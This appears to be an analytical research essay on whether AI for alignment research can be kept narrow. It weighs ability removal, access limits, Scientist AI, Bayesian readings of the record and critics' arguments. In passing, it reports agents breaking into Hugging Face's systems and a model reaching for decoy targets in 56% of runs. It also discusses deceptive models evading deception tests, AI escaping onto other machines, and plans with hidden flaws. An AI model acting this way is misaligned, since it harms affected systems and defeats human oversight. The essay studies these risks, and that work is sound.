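Distillation lets a developer choose what a general model passes on to a new one. Rathi and Radford cite an experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained a new model from scratch to imitate an unlearned one. The student matched a model that had seen only harmless data. Unlearning may leave a topic in the teacher's weights, but the student has little chance to learn it if it no longer shows in the teacher's output. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the students had at most 500 million weights, and Lee's team tested the removal with up to 500 steps of further training.

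Nobody has published a similar experiment that distils a general model into a research specialist. Distillation would ease the shortage of alignment text, because the general model could write as much as the student model needed. The smallest amount of training text in Apple's study was 120 billion tokens, which would cost $1.2 million to generate at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. But the models Apple trained on that amount had only 1.3 billion weights, and a student able to do research would need far more weights and far more text.

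The student would also have to be trained from scratch, because one built from a pretrained open model to save money would keep that model's broad knowledge. Even a student trained from scratch on research transcripts would learn to program, because the transcripts would be full of code.

### Withholding tools and information

Narrowing access is much easier than removing abilities, and it works with any model. Leike's 2022 plan relied on it heavily. Filtering also has to be combined with it, because a model can use information it wasn't trained on. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions about a paper well when given its abstract. A filtered model with unrestricted web search could therefore regain much of what filtering removed, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool would need the model less. They suggest that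 a provider could keep sensitive documents in a separate database and open it only to trusted users.

An alignment agent might lose little from such an arrangement. In Anthropic's August study, a stored literature survey seemed to make up for the loss of internet access, though only in a single run. Other restrictions would limit it more, since an agent can't do experiments without running code or train models without graphics processors.

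Access restrictions work only while the barriers around the model hold. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment that used the hardest tasks from the same test and planted decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, a newer and more capable model, never did. Astra's result shows that training can make a model more likely to stay within its limits, but this improves the model's alignment without narrowing its abilities. A badly aligned research agent with strong computer skills would be the hardest kind to confine.

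### What an alignment researcher can't do without

The removal methods work best on subjects that only a small share of documents teach and that the model rarely needs for other work. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge, such as facts about particular pathogens, but much less well for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. Programming and machine-learning skills fit neither category well. They are abilities that a model learns from a very large part of its training data and uses in nearly every research task.

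| Ability | Use in alignment research | Main concern | Evidence on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of pathogens | Almost none | Biological weapons | Good, in models up to 35 billion weights |
| Nuclear physics | Almost none | Nuclear weapons | Good, in models up to 5 billion weights |
| Knowledge of computer security | Some, for building safe test environments | Attacks on computers | Promising on written tests |
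| Programming | Constant | Finding and exploiting flaws in software | One rare language only |
| Machine-learning skill | Constant | Removing other models' safeguards; building more capable successors | None in these studies |
| Understanding of how AI systems behave | Constant | Passing safety tests dishonestly | None in these studies |

The last three rows are hard to avoid because the useful and harmful versions of each skill involve much the same steps. To debug a training script, a programmer reads unfamiliar code, guesses where it departs from what its author intended, and writes an input to test the guess. Someone looking for a security flaw does the same. An agent that can train deception out of a model could probably also train it in. An agent that designs tests for deception has to know which signs reveal a deceptive model, and if it were deceptive, it could use that knowledge to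 avoid detection.

Machine-learning skill also weakens the other removals. An alignment agent that fine-tunes models every day has most of what it would need to teach a copy of itself a missing subject, though it would still need the data. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the main obstacle for a human attacker, and note that the documents and questions behind the WMDP tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

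Some narrowing within programming may still be possible. Roland and colleagues isolated Lisp, and a developer could perhaps do the same for the internal workings of browsers and operating systems, which alignment researchers seldom touch. This would make attacks on such software harder without removing the Python skills that experiments need. Nobody has tested this approach, and a model that reads code well could recover some of the missing details from documentation, much as the filtered models learned from abstracts.

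### Coding and cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, a system for rating dangerous abilities. Astra was its first model to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI's evidence included expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

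Astra is a general-purpose model that OpenAI sells for ordinary office work and programming, so it is a clear case of a dangerous ability appearing in a general product. It is less clear whether the ability came from coding skill. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity" in the same model, but did not say that one had produced the other. The September announcement did not attribute the rating to coding either.

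The first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical, was GPT-5.3-Codex, from its coding line. Fortune (2026) attributed the rating to the model's skill at "coding and reasoning", though that wording is the magazine's. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model from Meta, warns that models with strong coding abilities may also be able to automate cybersecurity tasks. The model it assessed did no better on those tasks than other open models, so a focus on code does not by itself make a model unusually dangerous.

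These sources support a link between the two abilities but don't show how strong it is. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in how much programming they learned, then compare their scores on hacking tasks. Without such a test, a developer can't know how much coding ability a research agent could have before its cyber ability became a serious problem.

OpenAI left the ability in Astra rather than trying to make the model narrower, so protection depends on how the model behaves and who has access. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring, and at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. In its tests of attempts to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

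### Knowledge without agency

Two proposals would keep a system's broad knowledge but change its mix of strengths. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed the first, Scientist AI, in 2025. It would be non-agentic, meaning it would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Because the system would consider several competing theories at once, it should be less prone to overconfident answers than current models.

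Bengio and colleagues suggested that the system could speed up science, including AI safety research, by proposing hypotheses and predicting the results of experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. Neither use requires the system to be ignorant of biology or programming. The system is meant to be safe because it has no goals, so the design, if it worked, would avoid the problem that useful and dangerous skills overlap.

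It is uncertain how well a system without agency could do research. Wen and colleagues' agents did better when they could test their own assumptions. A Scientist AI could recommend such tests, but a person or another program would have to run them and report the results. If a program carried out every recommendation in a loop, the combination would behave much like an agent, and much of the safety argument would then depend on how people had set up the loop.

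Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Donors gave it about $30 million in initial funding, about a fifth of what MiniMax spent on research computing in a year. Although LawZero was founded to build a different kind of AI, it planned to start from existing open general-purpose models and show that the method worked before seeking money for larger systems. Nobody has yet compared a Scientist AI with the agents that already do alignment research.

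### Strengthening alignment skills first

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, made the other proposal in 2026. They would change the order in which abilities arrive. If AI becomes able to automate safety research at time $t_s$ and reaches some more dangerous milestone at time $t_d$, the aim is to increase

$$t_d - t_s$$

mainly by bringing $t_s$ forward. A developer would do this by concentrating on the abilities that hold back safety work, without pushing general ability any faster than necessary. Greenblatt and Stastny think that an AI fit for the job must be broadly aligned, good at AI research, and good at messy conceptual questions that have no answer key. They expect it to be safer to hand over the work to a less capable model, and accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

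The proposal depends on abilities being separable enough that developers can improve one before another, as in the "contingent" world that Burnham described. The evidence for that world comes mostly from skills with clear scores, such as operating software and mathematics. Conceptual reasoning has no clear score, so it may be harder to improve separately.

A more serious objection is that the missing abilities hold back ordinary AI research too. Today's models misjudge evidence and choose poor research directions, and a company building a more capable successor wants to fix that as much as an alignment team does. If a better method of conceptual reasoning brought both dates forward by six months, the gap between them would stay the same and everyone would have six months less to prepare. Techniques also spread in unexpected ways. Asking a model to think step by step began as a prompting trick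 and helped inspire the reasoning models that improved at mathematics, science and programming together.

Supporters can answer that alignment research depends more on conceptual judgement than capabilities research does, so improving a model's conceptual judgement should help alignment research more. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the difference. To do that, a team would have to improve one conceptual skill in a model and then test the model on both kinds of research. This would be difficult because there is no reliable way to score conceptual work in either field.

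People also disagree about what holds alignment research back. If the main obstacle is that AI systems reason poorly about open questions, it makes sense to improve that skill first, but if it is that people can't trust an AI's work on questions they can't check, a smarter system could make matters worse. Critics of the proposal would rather spend the effort on alignment itself, for instance on stopping models from behaving differently when they notice they are being tested. Greenblatt and Stastny also assume that AI can automate safety work before it becomes too dangerous to use for that, which is disputed.

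## Does the record undercut the plan for a narrow researcher?

Critics of the narrow-researcher plan can build an argument on the history of AI research assistants since 2023:

1. Only general systems have been broadly useful for research.
2. The reason is that research requires breadth, and not that nobody paid for narrow systems.
3. The breadth that research requires amounts to dangerous generality.
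4. So nobody can build a useful narrow researcher.

The conclusion follows if research requires breadth and such breadth is dangerous. The history in step 1 is only evidence that research requires breadth, and the strength of that evidence depends on what people have tried.

### What general models have been good for

The phrase "broadly useful" makes the opening claim almost true by definition. A probe that detects deception does only one job, so it isn't broadly useful, but it could still be the most valuable tool in a laboratory. A more informative claim is that several general models have carried out a long series of research steps, and no published narrow system clearly has.

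Models have helped more with code than with thinking about research problems, though. The essay *LLMs for Alignment Research* describes working with an earlier generation of models. They sometimes wrote junk code, but the author could keep pointing out mistakes until the code ran. Conversations about technical AI safety produced only "garbage". Models have improved a lot since then, and Anthropic's agents have found fixes for ten alignment failures in cases where a program could score the results. But when Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open questions, the agents did all the engineering and made poor decisions about what to study.

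Most of the practical help since 2023 has therefore been with engineering. A system that knew programming, machine learning and enough English to follow instructions might have given much of it. Breadth seems most necessary for research judgement, but general models have not yet shown that judgement, so their success can't be evidence that breadth supplies it. A critic may be right that a narrower model has no chance if even the broadest ones lack judgement, but that prediction rests on technical arguments, such as the argument that research is a chain of unlike tasks, and the record adds little to them.

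### Missing systems or missing money

Narrow AI researchers may be missing because of a selection effect. Whatever decides which cases enter a record also shapes the pattern people see in it. Suppose a drug long out of patent might cure a rare disease. No company wants to pay for a trial, because competitors could then sell the same pills. If nobody has shown after ten years that the drug works, a doctor should learn almost nothing from this, since there would have been no trial whether or not it worked.

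Bayes' rule gives a way to estimate how much this matters. Let $B$ be the hypothesis that research requires breadth, $F$ the hypothesis that narrow routes work but went unfunded, and $R$ the record, in which every broadly useful assistant is a general model. Then

$$P(B \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(R \mid B)\,P(B) + P(R \mid F)\,P(F)}$$

As an illustration, the record might have a 95% probability if research requires breadth, and 80% if narrow routes work but went unfunded. The second figure is high because only a low-budget success by a university group or a start-up would have changed the record. Someone who starts with even odds would then put the probability that research requires breadth at $0.475 / (0.475 + 0.400)$, or 54%.

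The record would be much stronger evidence if developers had spent heavily on narrow researchers and failed. A workable approach can still fail through bad luck or poor execution, but several well-funded failures in a row would be surprising, say 30% likely. Using 30% instead of 80% would raise a 50% probability that the approach is unworkable to 76%.

| Initial belief that research requires breadth | After the record, if nobody funded narrow attempts | After the record, if well-funded narrow attempts failed |
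|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 44% |
| 50% | 54% | 76% |
| 80% | 83% | 93% |

If nobody funded narrow attempts, the record should change people's beliefs by only three or four percentage points.

The real attempts fall between these two cases, but closer to the unfunded one. Neural architecture search used a lot of computing power for its time but automated only one step of research. The closest to a well-funded failure is Galactica, Meta's science model, which a general model overtook within months. But Meta released it before research agents existed, and nobody tested it as one. AlphaFold was well funded and succeeded, but in a field that suited a narrow system unusually well. OpenAI promised its superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it. In any case, the team planned to align a general model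 that other people would train.

None of these was a well-funded attempt to build a narrow alignment researcher. If Galactica and the architecture searches lower the 80% to 65%, an initial estimate of 50% rises to 59%.

A critic could object that the drug example is too generous to the narrow plan. Nobody wanted to pay for the drug trial, but laboratories badly want AI that can do research, and OpenAI ranks an automated researcher among its first goals. The critic would say that if a narrow system could do the job, a company with that much money would have found out.

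The record is fair evidence against the idea that narrow researchers would be much better or much cheaper than general ones. It is weaker evidence against the plan, which only needs a narrow researcher to be good enough. A company that sells a general model anyway would adapt it for research even if a narrow system could do the work nearly as well, because the company gains nothing from leaving out the other abilities.

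The calculation also leaves out a third possibility, that research requires broad training but not all the abilities that come with it. The studies that compared models of equal size fit this best, since the strongest specialists shared a long stage of general training before they specialised. If this is right, a developer would have to train a model broadly and then remove the abilities that research doesn't need. Commercial developers rarely have a reason to do that, so the record would look the same as if research required broad ability. If each of the three possibilities starts at a third, and the record is 95% likely under both hypotheses that involve breadth and 80% likely if narrow researchers have only lacked funding, then the two breadth hypotheses each rise only to 35%.

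*Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* criticizes the proposal to strengthen alignment skills first. Its author doubts that developers can improve one thinking skill in a language model without improving others, and cites work in which training on logic problems raised scores on unrelated mathematics benchmarks. The author would reconsider if someone showed gains in a narrow ability that did not come from a more general mechanism.

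Cao and colleagues' legal fine-tuning comes close to such an example, because it made Llama much better at picking the right summary of a court ruling from a list and made it worse at a general law exam. But picking a summary is very different from the conceptual reasoning that worries the author.

### Plans that are narrow and still matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think any system able to do this kind of work would be dangerous. They defend this claim in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One page, *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, discusses a proposal they heard from senior people in AI. A company would build an AI with great rhetorical skill and use it only to persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI development. The AI would only talk, so it would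 never need a laboratory or a robot.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to persuade almost anyone would have to predict in detail how people would react and steer them towards an unlikely outcome. The same abilities would work on other problems, including how to get free of its operators. They say that nobody should be surprised if an AI trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, and that it would be foolish to rely on a plan that requires it to fail at this. They think the same reasoning applies to AI systems that do alignment research, and write that they "haven't been able to find any narrow-but-effective plans".

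The comparison works better the more similar the useful and dangerous tasks are. It fits programming and hacking well but biology badly, because developers can remove a model's knowledge of pathogens with little damage to the rest. An AI alignment researcher without knowledge of biology could still program and train models, so it might still be able to attack computers. Whether that makes it dangerously general depends on how much harm an AI could do with computer skills alone. Yudkowsky and Soares would say it could do a great deal of harm, since an AI that escapes onto other machines can look for whatever it lacks.

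Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a proposal for an AI that only outputs mathematical proofs, which a trusted program then checks. Leike's theorem-proving engine was one such system. They accept that people could use it with very little contact with the AI, but ask which theorem would stop the next, less restricted AI from causing a disaster. They argue that "I am safe to use" is an English sentence that mathematics offers no way to prove. If researchers could state exactly what it means for a vast computation to be safe, they would know so much about intelligence that they could probably skip the proof and design a safe AI directly.

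They complain that supporters of such plans describe the AI as able to do only one harmless thing when the subject is danger, but as able to do something that changes the world when the subject is benefit. They add that computers surpassed people at chess in the 1990s without transforming the economy, and that people began to expect large economic changes only when ChatGPT arrived.

But Yudkowsky and Soares set a very high bar by requiring a single narrow result to save the world. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), thinks that looking for one decisive act misleads people, because many modest improvements by many groups could together have the same effect. He suggests, for example, that AI might prove enough of the world's software secure to make it much harder for a rogue AI to break into computers. A proof engine could do part of this, although people would still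 have to specify what "secure" means for each program. The engine would reduce the danger from a misaligned AI without solving alignment.

The disagreement is partly about what alignment research will turn out to involve. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a real solution would require understanding intelligence far better than anyone does now, and that scientists have made only a little progress on this in seventy years. They think an AI able to supply the missing understanding would be clever enough to plan and deceive, and that people would struggle to tell its correct proposals from its mistakes or traps. If people kept rejecting plans with visible flaws, the AI would eventually produce one whose flaws they couldn't see.

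If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, narrow tools can't do the central part of the work. If alignment instead consists of many separate problems, such as detecting deception or making training methods more reliable, narrow tools can do some of it and already have. Anthropic's agents reduced ten failures, which is some evidence that parts of the problem can be worked on separately. But the agents corrected misbehaviour in small models, and Yudkowsky and Soares would not regard this as progress on the hard part.

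### Tasks that need all of intelligence

*OpenAI’s Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T* assesses whether the goals in OpenAI's 2022 plan are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Under "achievable", it calls implausible the idea that an AI could contribute to alignment research while being too narrow to be dangerous. People have described much easier problems as AGI-complete, meaning that solving one would take roughly the full range of human abilities. The critique also faults OpenAI for admitting that the least capable useful system might already be dangerous without analysing that possibility.

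When a reader asked which easier problems were AGI-complete, the author suggested fully self-driving cars, recognising objects in images, robust self-replicating machines and robots that work with people. The author also predicted that there would be no period longer than three months in which an AI could contribute as much to alignment as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* but could not drive from New York to San Francisco. The reader thought writing the book was the narrower task.

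The list is a weak argument for AGI-completeness, because purpose-built programs recognise objects in images and drive taxis in some cities, and they can't do much else. The term comes from computer science, where researchers prove that a fast method for one problem in a class would give a fast method for the others. Nobody has proved anything like that for driving and writing books, and the author concedes that no rigorous treatment of the idea exists. The chain of unlike tasks is a better reason to think research needs breadth, though people can do some of the tasks that a narrow system can't.

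*OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, a commentary on the 2023 announcement, argues similarly that a human-level alignment researcher would need such general skills and knowledge that it would in effect be an AGI. Its makers would also have little room for error, since a system below human level would not help and one above it would be too hard to align. The commentary adds that "human-level" may not describe anything real, because AI's strengths are so different from people's. This last point helps defenders of the narrow plan, because a system with uneven abilities could be excellent at research tasks and poor at others. But it could also be good at hacking and poor at judging evidence.

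### Barak's doubt that alignment is narrow

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, criticizes the plan on different grounds in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. In the version he describes, a company builds an expert AI researcher, has it solve alignment, and then deploys safe general AI. The hope is that an AI researcher would be easier to make safe than a general AI because its task is narrower and leaves fewer openings for attack. Barak supports using AI for safety research but doesn't expect the plan to work as written.

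He finds it unclear how narrow the problem is. Governing any intelligence, human or artificial, is partly a social task, so better technical research addresses only part of it. An automated scientist would also have to browse the web, use data from many sources and install other people's software, and an attacker could plant something harmful in any of these. A system with narrow abilities could therefore still need broad access.

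Barak also doubts that the plan's steps would happen in order. He expects companies to deploy powerful agents widely before anyone has an expert AI researcher, which would leave no time to solve alignment first. Events so far fit this fairly well. OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra for office work and programming while its own staff still chose the research directions. But Barak assumes that AI will keep developing as larger versions of today's general models. A funder who built a narrow researcher would be trying to change the order of events, and nobody knows whether this would work.

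He also doesn't expect a single brilliant insight to solve safety. He compares it with computer security, which depends on many layers of protection and on the slow work of getting people to adopt them. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that files have not changed, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used MD5 in 2020. An excellent alignment method discovered by a narrow researcher would face the same delay. Barak would therefore devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to safety at all times, instead of saving the effort until the AI researcher arrives.

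A narrow researcher may still be possible to build. But if Barak is right, it would achieve less than its supporters hope, which is a separate reason to give the plan lower priority.

### Help so far and help that would be enough

General-purpose models are about as broad as any AI system has been, and they have assisted researchers for more than three years without a catastrophe. This appears to refute the claim that the breadth needed for useful research is dangerous. They have done some harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, but it was far from catastrophic, and people have done a lot of useful work with the models.

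The difficulty is that "useful" covers a very wide range. Let $h$ be the level of ability at which AI gives the kind of help it gives now, $s$ the level at which its help would be sufficient to solve alignment, and $d$ the level at which it could cause a catastrophe if its aims were bad. Experience so far supports

$$h < d$$

but a plan that relies on AI being too weak to be dangerous needs

$$s < d$$

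The first inequality holds whether $s$ is just above $h$ or far beyond $d$, so the safety of today's help is not direct evidence about whether sufficient help would be safe. It does rule out the strongest form of the critics' claim, that any system broad enough to assist with research at all is already catastrophic.

Carlsmith calls the range between $s$ and $d$ a sweet spot, although his version requires AI that could radically improve society's ability to handle the problem, not necessarily solve it. He takes seriously the "no sweet spot view", on which AI able to help that much could also disempower humanity. Even if the range exists, it might be so small that developers pass through it in weeks, or people might be unable to get useful work out of AI that has the necessary abilities. He also suggests that different kinds of help may become available at different levels of capability. For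 example, AI might be able to help rival companies or countries negotiate a slowdown before it could do alignment research.

People who deny that any level of AI capability is both safe and sufficient for alignment research usually start from what the research involves. An AI that can work out the hidden aims of other AI systems has most of what it needs to examine its own. It will also have to weigh conflicting instructions, because no set of instructions covers everything, and an AI that stopped to ask about every trade-off would get nothing done. If its aims differ from those of its developers, it will probably notice. These critics also argue that even if a safe and sufficient level exists, present methods are too crude to aim for it, and companies in a race would not stop there.

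Greenblatt and Stastny, who proposed strengthening alignment skills first, take a more hopeful view in *How do we more safely defer to AIs*. They would hand safety work over to AI systems only slightly more capable than needed to automate it. They accept that people can't control a badly aligned AI beyond some level of capability, so the AI would have to be trustworthy by then. Their hope depends on the claim that aligning an AI about as good as the best human experts may be far easier than aligning one that greatly exceeds them, and that less capable AI can help with the easier task. On this view, whether an AI at that level would have bad aims is also an open question, so bad aims shouldn't be assumed.

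Greenblatt, Stastny and their critics mostly agree that an AI able to take over safety research would be dangerous if misaligned, but they disagree about how hard it would be to make that AI trustworthy. The researcher Greenblatt and Stastny describe would develop its own successors and make strategic decisions, so it would clearly be broad. Their plan could succeed even if a narrow researcher were impossible. OpenAI's 2022 plan depended more on narrowness, because part of its case was that a narrower system would be easier to align.

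Some supporters of automated alignment answer that no AI has to solve the whole problem, because each one only has to align a slightly more capable successor. This would bring the sufficient level much closer to today's. But the risk accumulates with each handover. If each has a 98% chance of success and a failure is permanent, the chance that all succeed is about 82% for ten handovers and about 50% for 34. These figures hold only if each step is as easy as the last, and more capable systems may fail in new ways. A method that stops a model from inventing facts, for example, may do little to stop it from flattering its users.

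### How much help is enough

How far today's AI help falls short of what is needed depends on how much of the alignment problem is left, and estimates of that differ enormously. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expected current methods to be enough. In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no more progress.

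At the other extreme, *Diagram early handoff improve conceptual reasoning* describes a careful company with a rival three months from runaway AI progress. By the paper's guess, the company would need 25 to 125 years' worth of intellectual progress to build extremely powerful AI safely, so it would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast to finish in three months. OpenAI's agents do 3.1 days of work for each day of human work, which makes the total about four times the human effort alone, even if an hour of agent work counts as much as an hour of a researcher's. The company could run many more agents, but that would help only if the work could be done in parallel and people could trust the results. The paper also assumes that human-level conceptual reasoning would be enough, and conceptual reasoning is where today's agents are weakest.

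If Garriga-Alonso is right, present models or their close successors can already help enough, and a narrow researcher is hardly necessary. If the estimate of 25 to 125 years is right, today's record covers only a tiny part of what people need to know. A narrow researcher would matter most if the truth is somewhere in between, where serious work remains but a limited system could do it.

The order in which abilities arrive could also work against the plan. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that companies can judge capabilities work by objective measures such as revenue, and can recover from most failures. They have to judge alignment work by fallible human opinion, and one failure might be permanent. Capabilities research may therefore always be easier to automate, so dangerous systems could arrive before AI can help enough with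 alignment. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* likewise considers it plausible that nobody will be able to produce the key insights before dangerously powerful AI exists.

Bowkis and colleagues analyse a plan that starts with agents writing code, running experiments and designing tests. Developers would have to confirm that these agents are not scheming. Current agents do much of this empirical work. The harder step comes later, when people rely on agents to judge whether a new system is safe, a task that nobody can reliably score. Success at the early tasks is weak evidence of how well agents, broad or narrow, would do at the later one.

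### The case for specialised AI

Other people think the world should choose specialised AI over general AI, at least until someone solves alignment. They think narrow systems could deliver most of the expected benefits of general AI, including new medicines, cleaner energy and safer transport. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without any model of itself or its place in the world, so it has no reason to protect itself or seek power. People choose its problems and decide what to do with its answers, so controlling it mostly means controlling its users. Supporters of specialised AI accept that it would take longer and cost more, that people could misuse it, and that interacting narrow systems might together behave like a general one.

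The argument fits alignment research less well than protein folding. An AI that understands AI systems in detail has much of what it needs to understand itself, so the reason AlphaFold seems safe would not apply to it.

One way to keep each system narrow would be to split the researcher's work among several systems. *The sensible way forward for AI alignment* is pessimistic about automated alignment research, because a researcher able to fix a dangerous AI would need to be more powerful than that AI and would become the new danger. It allows for only one possible route, a set of very narrow modules, each superhuman at its own task. One module might search for suspicious activations, another might prove theorems about training methods, and a third might propose experiments.

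No single module could plan an escape, but the whole set, connected by a program that passes results between them, could do research. The system's breadth would then depend on the connecting program. If people connected the modules, the set would resemble a laboratory with very good instruments, which is close to how alignment researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders now. If an AI connected them, it would have to understand every module's output and decide what to try next, and developers would probably use a general-purpose model.

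Many defenders of specialised AI could accept that a narrow alignment researcher is impossible. They would say that if the only AI that can solve alignment is too dangerous to build, nobody should build it, and people can still use AlphaFold. Yudkowsky and Soares also want people to stop building ever more capable general AI, but they don't rely on a narrow researcher. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of their institute would rather people enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the enhanced researchers.

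### From "nobody has" to "nobody can"

How well the argument supports its conclusion depends on which kind of researcher it concerns.

| Kind of AI researcher | Does a narrow version exist? | Does it require breadth? | Would that breadth be dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument for one measurement, such as a probe | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Assistant that runs experiments people choose | No | Broad training probably, broad ability unclear | Mainly through computer and machine-learning skills |
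| Researcher that replaces human experts | No, and no general version exists either | Probably | Probably, if misaligned |

The conclusion that AI for research must be general is false for instruments. It is plausible for a researcher that replaces human experts, but the history of research assistants has little to do with that case, since no AI of any kind has done the job. The history bears most directly on assistants, but even there it is weak evidence, because nobody has made a serious attempt at a narrow one.

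Uncertainty about each premise also adds up. Someone who sees a 59% chance that research requires breadth, and a two-in-three chance that such breadth would be dangerous, would put the chance of both at only about 39%. The plan could still fail for Barak's reasons, or because a narrow researcher would arrive too late.
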